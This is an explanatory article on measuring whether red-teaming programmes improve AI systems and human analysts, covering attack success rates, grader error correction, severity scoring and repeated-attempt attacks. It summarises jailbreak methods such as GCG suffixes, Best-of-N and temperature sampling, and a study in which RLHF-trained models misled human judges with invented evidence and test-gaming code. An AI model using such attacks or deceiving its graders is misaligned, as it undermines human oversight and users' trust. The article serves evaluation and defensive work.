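# Evaluating red-teaming programmes: measuring improvement in AI systems and human analysts

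## What a red-teaming programme is and what would count as improvement

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system, plan or organisation to find its weaknesses before a real opponent does. The attackers, called the red team, may be people, software or both. Their target may be a battle plan, a computer network, an AI model or the judgment of the people who rely on such a model. A red-teaming programme repeats the exercise, with repairs in between, and its sponsors expect each repetition to leave the target stronger. It is hard to check whether this happens, because the attacks that guide the repairs are often also the only evidence of whether the repairs worked.

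### From war games to language models

The "red" in red-teaming goes back to Kriegsspiel, a war game that Prussian officers played in the 1820s, according to The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service. Blue pieces stood for their own blue-uniformed army and red pieces for the enemy. Other armed forces took up the method. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, gives an example in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). Games at the US Naval War College between 1923 and 1935 showed that aircraft carriers could act independently of the battle fleet, and this influenced which ships the Navy bought.

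The Board used the term broadly to include teams that play the adversary, devil's advocates who attack an organisation's assumptions, and outsiders who give a senior official an independent opinion. In intelligence work, this can mean having a second group study the same evidence afresh. A committee under Donald Rumsfeld did so in 1998 with the data on ballistic missiles, and disagreed with the intelligence agencies about the threat. This kind of red-teaming tests human reasoning. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, draws on a year in US Central Command's red team and calls the work "an internal audit of thought". The US Army founded a red-teaming school in 2004, after the planning failures of the Iraq war, which closed in 2021.

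Computer security developed its own version of red-teaming in the 1960s, when experts began breaking into mainframes to test them. WTOP (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST now defines a red team as a group with authority to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems. AI developers borrowed the term from computer security, and its meaning became less clear. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many people take an AI red team to be a group of testers who try to make a model produce outputs that it should not. CSET (2024) found that at the 2024 DEF CON, a large hacker conference, "AI red teaming" had mostly become shorthand for attacks using prompts, the text that a user types in.

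OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for doing so: to discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, draw on expert knowledge and obtain an independent assessment. Testers of GPT-4o's speech functions, for example, found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, a problem that clearly needed fixing even without statistics.

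### One round

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online-safety regulator, works through a fictional case. A social media service with many young users wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, but worries that the chatbot will generate content about eating disorders. The service forms a team of employees and an outside specialist in child safety. They agree on what counts as eating-disorder content and invent personas, such as a child who comes across it while looking for exercise advice. They write prompts by hand, use a language model to produce variations until they have 10,000 prompts, and feed them all to the chatbot.

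Classifiers, programs that sort outputs into categories, then pick out the harmful responses. From these the team computes an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved their goal. The team finds that the chatbot produces distressing images more readily than distressing text, and that role-play requests work especially well as attacks. The service adds filters to the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Ofcom estimates the labour at 143 person-days, excluding the repairs.

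Some choices affect the result of a red-teaming exercise before testing begins. Ahmad and colleagues include which version of the model testers may use, the interface they use to access it and the instructions they receive. After testing, staff have to decide whether each troubling example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do.

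Attack and grading do not improve anything by themselves. Gerber recalls that in 2013 the Central Command red team challenged two assumptions in the command's plans: that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power once the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no clear process for turning them into formal contingency plans, and the existing plans stayed much as they were.

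A repair can also fail. Ofcom cites research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, on two chatbots made by OpenAI and Google. The companies had reportedly strengthened the chatbots' safeguards in 2023, but five months later the chatbots generated false narratives to the same degree as before. Ofcom elsewhere advises firms to repeat the test after every major change, but its fictional service launches its chatbot once the filters are in place, without running the 10,000 prompts again. A complete round therefore consists of attack, grading, repair and retest.

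### Four things that can change between rounds

In an invented example, outsiders send reports of security threats to a reports desk, where twenty analysts decide which ones are genuine. An AI assistant first reads each report, summarises it, checks it against other records and recommends accepting or rejecting it. The analyst makes the final decision. A red team adds its own hostile reports to the incoming ones. Some are forgeries meant to fool the analyst directly, and some contain text meant to mislead the assistant so that its summary misleads the analyst.

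Real organisations face something similar even without a red team. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how open-source projects used to receive AI-generated bug reports that looked right but were wrong. Such reports take almost no effort to produce but a great deal of time to answer.

In spring the desk handles 200 reports, 40 of them planted by the red team, and the analysts accept 16 of the 40 as genuine. Over the summer the desk installs a new version of the assistant and trains its analysts. In autumn the red team plants 40 new reports, and the analysts accept 8. The miss rate has halved, from 40% to 20%. A change in any one of four parts could have produced the whole drop, so the head of the desk cannot tell from these figures whether the desk has improved, or whether the assistant or the training was responsible.

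The target system is the most obvious thing that could improve. It includes the model and its filters, instructions and settings, and a change to any of these can alter the results. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testing an early model, before developers add safeguards, does not show how safe the final product will be. If the desk tested its old model without the usual filters in spring and its new model with them in autumn, it would learn little about the new model by comparing the results.

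The analysts change too, and not only because of training. Some leave, others gain experience, and all of them now know that the desk plants false reports. An analyst who has been fooled by one may start to reject anything odd. That analyst will accept fewer planted reports but may also reject dozens of genuine ones.

CSET lists the red team's composition among the reasons results shift over time, along with changes to the model and its guardrails. Effort also varies widely between exercises. According to Ofcom, OpenAI had 50 experts spend between 10 and 40 hours each on GPT-4, while Anthropic employed 324 crowdworkers over eight months to test a set of its models. The Defense Science Board's typical causes of failure include teams that do not take the assignment seriously and teams with too few resources to offer an interesting challenge. If the autumn red team had half the time and wrote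 clumsier forgeries, the desk's miss rate would fall even if nobody at the desk had improved.

Graders decide whether an attack succeeded, which takes judgement at the desk even though the red team knows which reports it planted. Suppose that in 8 of the 16 spring misses the analyst accepted the report but added a note of doubt. If the graders count such cases as misses in spring but not in autumn, the rule change alone can account for the entire improvement.

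Grading a model's output is harder still. One of Ofcom's interviewees said human reviewers become saturated at about 20 hours of material. Software also makes mistakes. In an earlier Ofcom study, one popular detection tool misjudged 87% of the true hate speech in a test set. If a model produced 100 hateful outputs of the same kind, that tool would detect about 13 of them. If a careful reader then replaced the tool, the count would rise nearly eightfold even though the model had not changed.

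A red-teaming programme aims to improve the target system and the analysts, and it uses a red team and graders to measure them. Improvement means that the system, the analysts or both working together would do better than before against equally strong attacks under the same grading. Working out how much of the improvement came from the system and how much from the analysts requires a further comparison, in which one changes and the other stays the same.

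### Why the number of findings is a poor measure

The number of weaknesses a red team found is its most readily available statistic, but it can be badly misleading. Firefox is a recent example. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 of the browser's security bugs a month throughout 2025, then 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to figures from Mozilla's chart reported in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026).

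Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, led to 22 fixes in one release, and that a search with an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview led to 271 in a release soon after. Users received the most repairs in the month with the most alarming count. The count rose because the testing changed, not because Firefox had suddenly got worse. One of the bugs Mozilla described was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla credits better models and better software for steering them, but the effort also grew, with more than 100 people contributing code.

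If a system has *N* weaknesses and the red team finds each one with probability *p*, the expected number of findings is *N* × *p*. Suppose the reports desk's assistant has 100 weaknesses and the spring red team finds each with probability 0.1. It will find about 10. If the desk repairs those 10 without creating new ones, 90 remain. A more skilled team with a probability of 0.3 will then find about 27, so the assistant will look worse although it has improved. A team that has cut its hours and has a probability of 0.05 will find four or five, and the sponsors will probably see the drop as success. Findings should eventually fall in a successful programme, but they also fall as soon as a red team stops looking.

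The count also depends on what people decide to count. Public advisories identify software vulnerabilities by CVE numbers, and for Firefox 150 Mozilla grouped 316 internally reported bugs under three of these numbers. According to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. They add that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Vendors do not have to assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities they find themselves. A total also leaves out severity. Of the 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview, Mozilla rated 180 as high, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

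Some of the best evidence in Mozilla's account comes from the model's failed attempts. Outside researchers had earlier escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects, and Mozilla had responded by locking those objects by default. Its engineers saw in the logs of the AI search that the model had tried many times to escape by the same route, and that the lock had stopped it. Such logs help show whether a repair works because they record failed attempts, which a list of findings leaves out.

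According to the Defense Science Board, the US Air Force's red team used another standard, counting its work as successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. Such a change shows that somebody acted on the findings, but not whether the change was an improvement.

### Finding failures and measuring them

Red teaming began as a way of finding examples of failure, and a single striking one was enough. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), researchers and developers now routinely use attack success rates to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a safeguard has worked. A rate used this way is an estimate of a system's vulnerability beyond the attacks tried, and a search for examples rarely provides the evidence needed for such an estimate.

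The two aims call for different behaviour from the red team. Ofcom praises human testers because they can adapt. If prompts that begin "tell me a story about" seem to work, for example, testers can spend the rest of their time on them. This is a sensible way to explore a weakness, but it raises the share of successful attacks as the exercise goes on, even though the model has not changed. Ofcom therefore warns that results are hard to compare even between two exercises at one organisation.

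DEF CON's public exercises came somewhat closer to measurement between 2023 and 2024. CSET reports that in 2023 participants looked for one-off prompts that would draw unwanted responses from several models. In 2024 they worked on a single model, and the organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document setting out how the model should behave. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, participants also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. Judges evaluated every report by hand.

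*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, was designed for comparison. Researchers tested two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack. Three judge models then reviewed every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Using the same requests and graders for both models removes two common causes of spurious differences. Because the judges reviewed only apparent successes, they could reject false ones but could not recover real ones that the initial grading missed. CSET suggests having testers attack the same model with and without its guardrails in a single exercise, so that the difference in results reflects what the guardrails contribute.

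Benchmarks are fixed tests that put the same prompts to every model. This allows comparison, but Ofcom notes that they are harder to update as attackers change their language and methods. OpenAI has combined open-ended and fixed testing. After open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps, staff had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from those the red teamers had written, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the bad requests. They could then repeat the test quickly and cheaply. The test covers only the kinds of failure that somebody had already thought of, so open-ended testing has to continue alongside it.

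Even a good result on both counts has a limit because, as CSET states, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. For the reports desk, the practical course is to divide the red team's time in autumn. The team can spend part of it inventing new deceptions, free to follow whatever works. It should spend the rest on planted reports that are of the same kind and difficulty as in spring, are new to both the analysts and the assistant's developers, and are graded by the spring rules. Only those reports can show whether the fall from 40% to 20% was real.

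## Defining success and checking the graders

The reports desk can compare its autumn and spring results only if somebody wrote down in spring what counted as a miss and how the red team chose its 40 reports. Published tests of AI models often lack such a record. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed studies of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many of the papers defined their attack success rate ambiguously or left its calculation out of the released code.

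### What to fix before the first round

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attacker with certain means achieves a certain kind of goal. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a framework in which this probability is undefined until the programme has fixed its success criteria, the distribution of goals, the attack conditions and the rule for combining attempts.

The success criteria define which responses to a given request count as failures of the system. A precise definition can still be a bad one. If every response containing the word "hibiscus" counted as a failure, graders would agree on their verdicts, but those verdicts would have nothing to do with safety.

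The distribution of goals determines which requests the red team tries to get answered and how much weight each kind receives. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Arena, a company that ranks AI models, picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations between people and AI. Arena then put them to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models complied in 18.9% of runs on fraud requests and 11.6% on cyberattack requests. Because users wrote the requests, this difference is some evidence of how the models behave in practice. If staff had invented both lists, the fraud requests might simply have been easier to get past the safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another.

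Attack conditions include the attacker's tools, time and access, and the settings of the target system. HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, has been run under two different sets of conditions. Its creators applied 16 attack methods to the requests and graded the responses with their own classifier. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HELM Safety leaderboard sends each request unchanged and uses another classifier. One model can therefore have two HarmBench scores that estimate different things.

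The programme also needs a rule for combining attempts, because the attack success rate is the share of goals achieved and an attacker may try for each goal many times. In Arena's test, the average rate was about 15% for single runs and 28.8% when at least one success in five runs counted as a success. Some rules also combine results across goals. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

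The reports desk could fit all this on one page. A miss is a planted report that the analyst accepts, with or without a note of doubt. Of the 40 planted reports, 30 are forgeries aimed at the analyst and 10 contain text aimed at the assistant. The red team has two weeks and knows the desk's procedures but not the assistant's instructions. One analyst decides on each report once.

### Two requirements for a fair comparison

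Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that the requests and graders used must match the stated definitions.

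Running the same procedure twice is neither sufficient nor always necessary for validity. For example, a company that tests a chatbot for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxic speech but different test material in English and French.

A red-teaming evaluation can be invalid before anyone launches an attack if its prompts don't test what they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that another research team had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak, and more than 80% in some categories. These figures are poor evidence of weak safeguards because some of the prompts asked for information that the policies, on any reasonable reading, allow. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work.

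The ten prompts about political activities were little better. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They found that answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two would not. Many of the prompts began with "Can you", so a model could say that it was able to help and ask for details without producing anything the policy forbade. Training a model to refuse all ten would lower its attack success rate but do very little to make people safer.

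### Grading how serious a success is

A pass-or-fail verdict treats a vague hint the same as a working weapon. Severity scores separate them, but designers of these scores disagree about what to measure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of AI graders, human labellers scored the model's willingness to help on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counted as harmful. Malicious code could therefore score 5 even if it would not run.

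Anthropic takes nearly the opposite approach in a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, where the starting point is what an attacker gains. Graders score four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
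- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Staff may raise the level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Code that does not run would probably be scored CJS-0, even if the model wrote it without refusing.

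Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times as serious as the one below, so an average level is misleading. If each step meant a factor of five, one CJS-4 finding would outweigh a hundred CJS-1 findings. A programme using such a scale does better to report the number of findings at each level.

Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it. The jailbreak would be rated serious then but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. Scoring against current tools makes sense for deciding what to repair first. But to find out whether a model has improved between two rounds, graders have to score both rounds against the tools of a single date, because otherwise the severity can fall while the model stays the same.

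Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, scores the request and the response separately. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that graders judge the request before they read the response. Otherwise, a harmless answer would make the request look innocent and a dangerous one would make it look malicious. Graders then score the response by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user given working code only has to point it at a target, but a user given an explanation must still write the code and find a target.

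The two scores together determine the severity. A working scanner (a program that looks for weaknesses) is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders score the conversation as a whole, since an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking parts. They also disregard cover stories, scoring a request framed as fiction by what it actually asks for.

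The more levels a grading scale has, the more detailed the checks on its graders need to be. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that reviewers rechecked 90 labelling assignments and reached 95% agreement, but only on whether a response was harmless or harmful. The recheck did not measure how often two people would agree on level 3 rather than level 4.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A programme that counts only successful attacks rewards repairs that block too much. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and the desk's assistant could achieve the same result by recommending that analysts reject every report, including the 160 genuine ones.

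The problem is acute in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask for much the same help. Anthropic sets the filters of its Fable 5 model to block a "safety margin" of requests that are harmless or only slightly risky, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin larger than for earlier models. A larger margin should lower the attack success rate but also block more legitimate users. Only a test that includes harmless requests can measure the second effect.

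Several tests now pair harmful requests with harmless ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that includes both harmless requests that sound dangerous and similar requests that are unsafe. Scale AI writes four versions of a prompt on the same topic and checks that the model grows more cautious as the risk rises. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered. Both kinds of request concern the same types of harm, and the index gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests.

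A combined score is convenient for ranking models but can hide changes between rounds. Suppose the refusal rate on harmful requests counts twice as much as the answer rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 90. After a repair, it refuses 99% and answers only 72%. It is much more secure and much less useful, but it still scores 90, since (2 × 99 + 72) / 3 = 90. A programme should report the two rates side by side, even if it also combines them.

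### What grader errors do to the rate

Graders make mistakes even when success is well defined. Two rates describe their accuracy. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the grader marks as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the grader marks as successes.

Suppose a red team pursues 1,000 goals and achieves 100. A grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 will on average count 90 of the 100 real successes and 90 of the 900 failures as successes. It reports a success rate of 18%, when the true rate is 10%. The developer then repairs the model, which lowers the true rate to 5%. The grader now counts 45 real successes and 95 failures, and reports a rate of 14%. The reported rate falls by only about 22%, although the repair halved the true rate.

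In general:

expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

If attacks rarely succeed, the second term dominates, and most reported successes may be mistakes.

The errors do more damage when they differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine systems A and B, each with a true rate of 0.5, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. The grader's expected rate is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A's responses, against 0.90 and 0.30 on B's:

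- System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

B looks considerably more dangerous, though the two systems are equally safe. Larger samples would only make the false difference look more certain. The grader's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so checking it would not expose the problem either.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem. Two graders often mistook a safe response peculiar to one model, Claude 2.1, for a harmful one. The attack method may also confuse a grader, since some jailbreaks append strings of nonsense to a request and produce garbled responses.

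*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how bad graders' errors can be. Researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench. An automated grader flagged responses as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses and found 1,437 harmful, a little over a fifth. The researchers then gave four other AI graders a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and attack. On average, these graders did only slightly better than a coin flip.

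One grader had already misjudged or at least flagged those responses, so they were unusually hard to grade. The same graders would surely do better on all the outputs of an exercise, because most are plain refusals. But a reported attack success rate counts the responses that looked like successes, so errors among those matter most.

Some attacks also unintentionally exploit the grader's errors. One method in the study, Best-of-N, can try up to 10,000 variations of a single request. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms over 10,000 harmless responses, and one is enough to record a success. Another method uses a grader's verdicts to refine its attacks, and may learn to produce harmless text that the grader marks as harmful.

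### Correcting the rate and when the correction fails

If a programme knows its grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. The equation above can be rewritten as:

expected rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Subtracting the FPR and dividing by the difference gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the grader in the first example, the spring figure becomes (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.10 and the later one becomes (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.05. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders. The error rates come from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the grader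 have labelled.

The correction becomes less reliable as the grader's TPR and FPR get closer together. A grader with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45 barely distinguishes successes from failures. The difference is 0.1, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, and the true success rate can't be recovered from the observed one.

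Low success rates are hard to measure even with a good grader. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and the programme estimates the FPR as 2% from 200 failed attacks. That estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the rate the programme wants to measure. The observed rate may even fall below the estimated FPR, which would make the corrected rate negative. Well-defended models often have success rates this low, and for them it is usually better to have people read every apparent success and a random sample of the apparent failures.

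Using error rates measured on another system is even riskier. If a programme measured the grader's error rates on system A and applied them to system B, it would estimate B's true rate as (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73. B's true rate is 0.5, so the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the raw 0.60.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem with models answering exam questions, where the same arithmetic applies. In simulations with a weak grader, a shared correction sometimes made the comparison between two models worse. Fiedler then used two AI graders on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The better grader's TPR − FPR was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. In one biology case, a shared correction ranked the worse model first with statistical confidence.

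Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for every model and checking whether it differs between models before trusting any corrected comparison. A match doesn't prove that one model's rates can safely be used to correct another's results. In the example of A and B, the difference is 0.60 for both, yet using A's rates to correct B's results gives the wrong answer. The programme therefore has to check TPR and FPR separately.

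A method that was steadier in Fiedler's simulations starts with human grades for a random sample of each system's own outputs. Suppose people find successes in 12% of the sample, while the AI grader reports 20% on the same sample and 18% on the full set. The sample then seems to contain slightly more successes than the full set, so the method lowers the human figure by part of that difference, with the proportion chosen to reduce random error. If the proportion is one half, the estimate is 12 + 0.5 × (18 − 20), or 11%. The grader's general tendency to exaggerate largely cancels out because it affects both of the grader's figures.

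A repaired model may refuse in a different style or write longer answers, which may change the grader's error rates. Each round of red-teaming therefore needs its own human-labelled sample.

### How far to trust human graders

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, so the programme has to check the humans too. Usually, two people grade the same outputs and the programme counts how often they agree. Raw agreement can look impressive when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If two graders each call 95 of 100 responses harmful but choose different responses as the five harmless ones, they still agree on 90. Assigning verdicts at random in the same proportions would produce agreement on about 90.5 on average.

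Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two graders have a kappa of about −0.05, even though they agree 90% of the time. *AdversaBench* (2026) also found high raw agreement but a kappa near zero in a panel of AI graders when most verdicts were the same.

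Graders can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether model-written programs were correct. Two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth.

That study mainly examined how training a model affects the people who grade its outputs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts the ratings. Wen and colleagues trained models this way on questions about long texts and on programming problems. They then had 35 people judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

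After training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The judges' false-positive rate, here the share of wrong outputs that they accepted, rose in all three experiments:

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings from chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
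| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models cited invented evidence more convincingly and wrote programs that passed the judges' own tests but failed harder ones. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness does not explain the result.

A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), weakened the study's broader conclusion. They found in the code that the training had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that supplied the ratings was not given the texts, so both it and the model being trained had little to rely on except how plausible an argument sounded. When they repeated the training with general ratings, the restored texts and a newer model, accuracy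 rose from 49% to 72%, and the ratings no longer improved at the expense of correctness.

They tested only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges. When they shortened the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the harmful pattern did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. The 2024 study is still good evidence that people's error rates can rise sharply when the outputs they judge change, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. A programme that uses its graders' approval to repair a model should still test those graders again afterwards, on outputs whose correctness it can establish independently.

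Some disagreements persist because people differ about what is harmful. For this reason, Artificial Analysis left bias, manipulation and ideological preference out of its first index and kept to harms that almost everyone condemns. That makes the score easier to defend, but a service where hate speech is the main concern cannot drop the category. It can write a rule for borderline cases before testing starts, then report the rate twice, once counting those cases as successes and once as failures. If a model had complied with all ten political prompts in the earlier example, the rate would have been between 10% and 80%. A range that wide suggests that the definition needs work before anyone uses it to compare models.

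### Regrading when the grader changes

Programmes replace their graders as better ones appear, and changing the grader can reverse a result. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet. A rule-based grader scored the attack as succeeding on 24% of goals for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a grader based on ChatGPT scored it as succeeding on 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

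A programme that changes its grader should therefore run the new one on the old transcripts and compare rounds only on grades from the same grader. It should also run both graders on the same human-labelled outputs to learn whether the new one is better or merely different. Fiedler notes that this is already common advice. The reports desk can regrade its spring reports under the autumn rule for notes of doubt.

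A programme can regrade its results only if it has kept enough of the record. For models that can use software tools, the record must include their actions as well as their final replies. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's tests, models took an action before eventually refusing. A programme that had saved only the refusals could not count those actions if it later decided that they mattered.

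## Measuring how hard the AI system is to break

An attacker whose request fails can send it again, reword it or bring in someone more skilled. An attack success rate therefore depends on how much effort the test allows, even when the goals and graders stay the same. Evaluators have measured that effort in attempts, hours, computing power and money, and the choice of measure can change which of two systems looks safer.

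### From one attempt to many

The simplest measure is the share of attackers' goals achieved in a single attempt. The testing company Gray Swan uses it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how likely 54 models are to comply on the first attempt with requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

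A patient attacker may do much better than these figures suggest. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* attempts all fail with that probability multiplied by itself *K* times. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If *p* is 0.01 and the attacker tries 100 times, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

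Real goals differ in difficulty, so evaluators must apply the formula to each goal separately and average the results. Suppose attackers pursue the same 100 goals against two systems. Against system A, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal. Against system B, attempts always succeed on one goal and never on the other 99. Both systems have an average success rate of 1% for a single attempt. With 100 attempts per goal, however, attackers achieve about 63 goals on average against system A and still only one against system B. Developers could repair system B by finding a single fault, while system A needs better protection across all goals.

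Trying each goal once would not distinguish the two systems, since attackers would succeed about once against either. With ten attempts per goal, they would achieve about ten goals against the leaky system and one against the cracked one.

These two systems are the extremes. If the average success rate in one attempt is *r*, the rate within *K* attempts lies between *r* and 1 − (1 − *r*)^*K*. The upper limit applies when all goals are equally hard, because then the fewest attempts are wasted on goals that other attempts would achieve anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% rate in one attempt is therefore compatible with any rate from 1.4% to about 76% within 100 attempts.

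Arena's success rate was about 15% for single runs and 28.8% within five runs. The second figure would have been about 56% if every request had had the same 15% chance on every model, and about 15% if repeating a request had never changed the result. Much of the success must have come from requests that certain models answered nearly every time.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. This is reasonable when software sends the same request repeatedly and the model's answers vary at random. A person should do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each refusal, and will do worse if the provider suspends their account.

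### Repeated sampling in published comparisons

Differences in the number of attempts have distorted published results. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a case in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, succeeded on 89% of requests. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, succeeded on 31%.

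Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts, while GCG had one. For Generation Exploitation, the model produced eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. An attack with only a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the two attacks' success rates cannot show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. One of these settings is the temperature, and raising it makes the model's choice of words more random. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the temperature increased.

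Raising the temperature made the model easier to break with repeated attempts, even though the average success rate per attempt stayed the same. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. With a success probability of *p* = 0.02 per attempt, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

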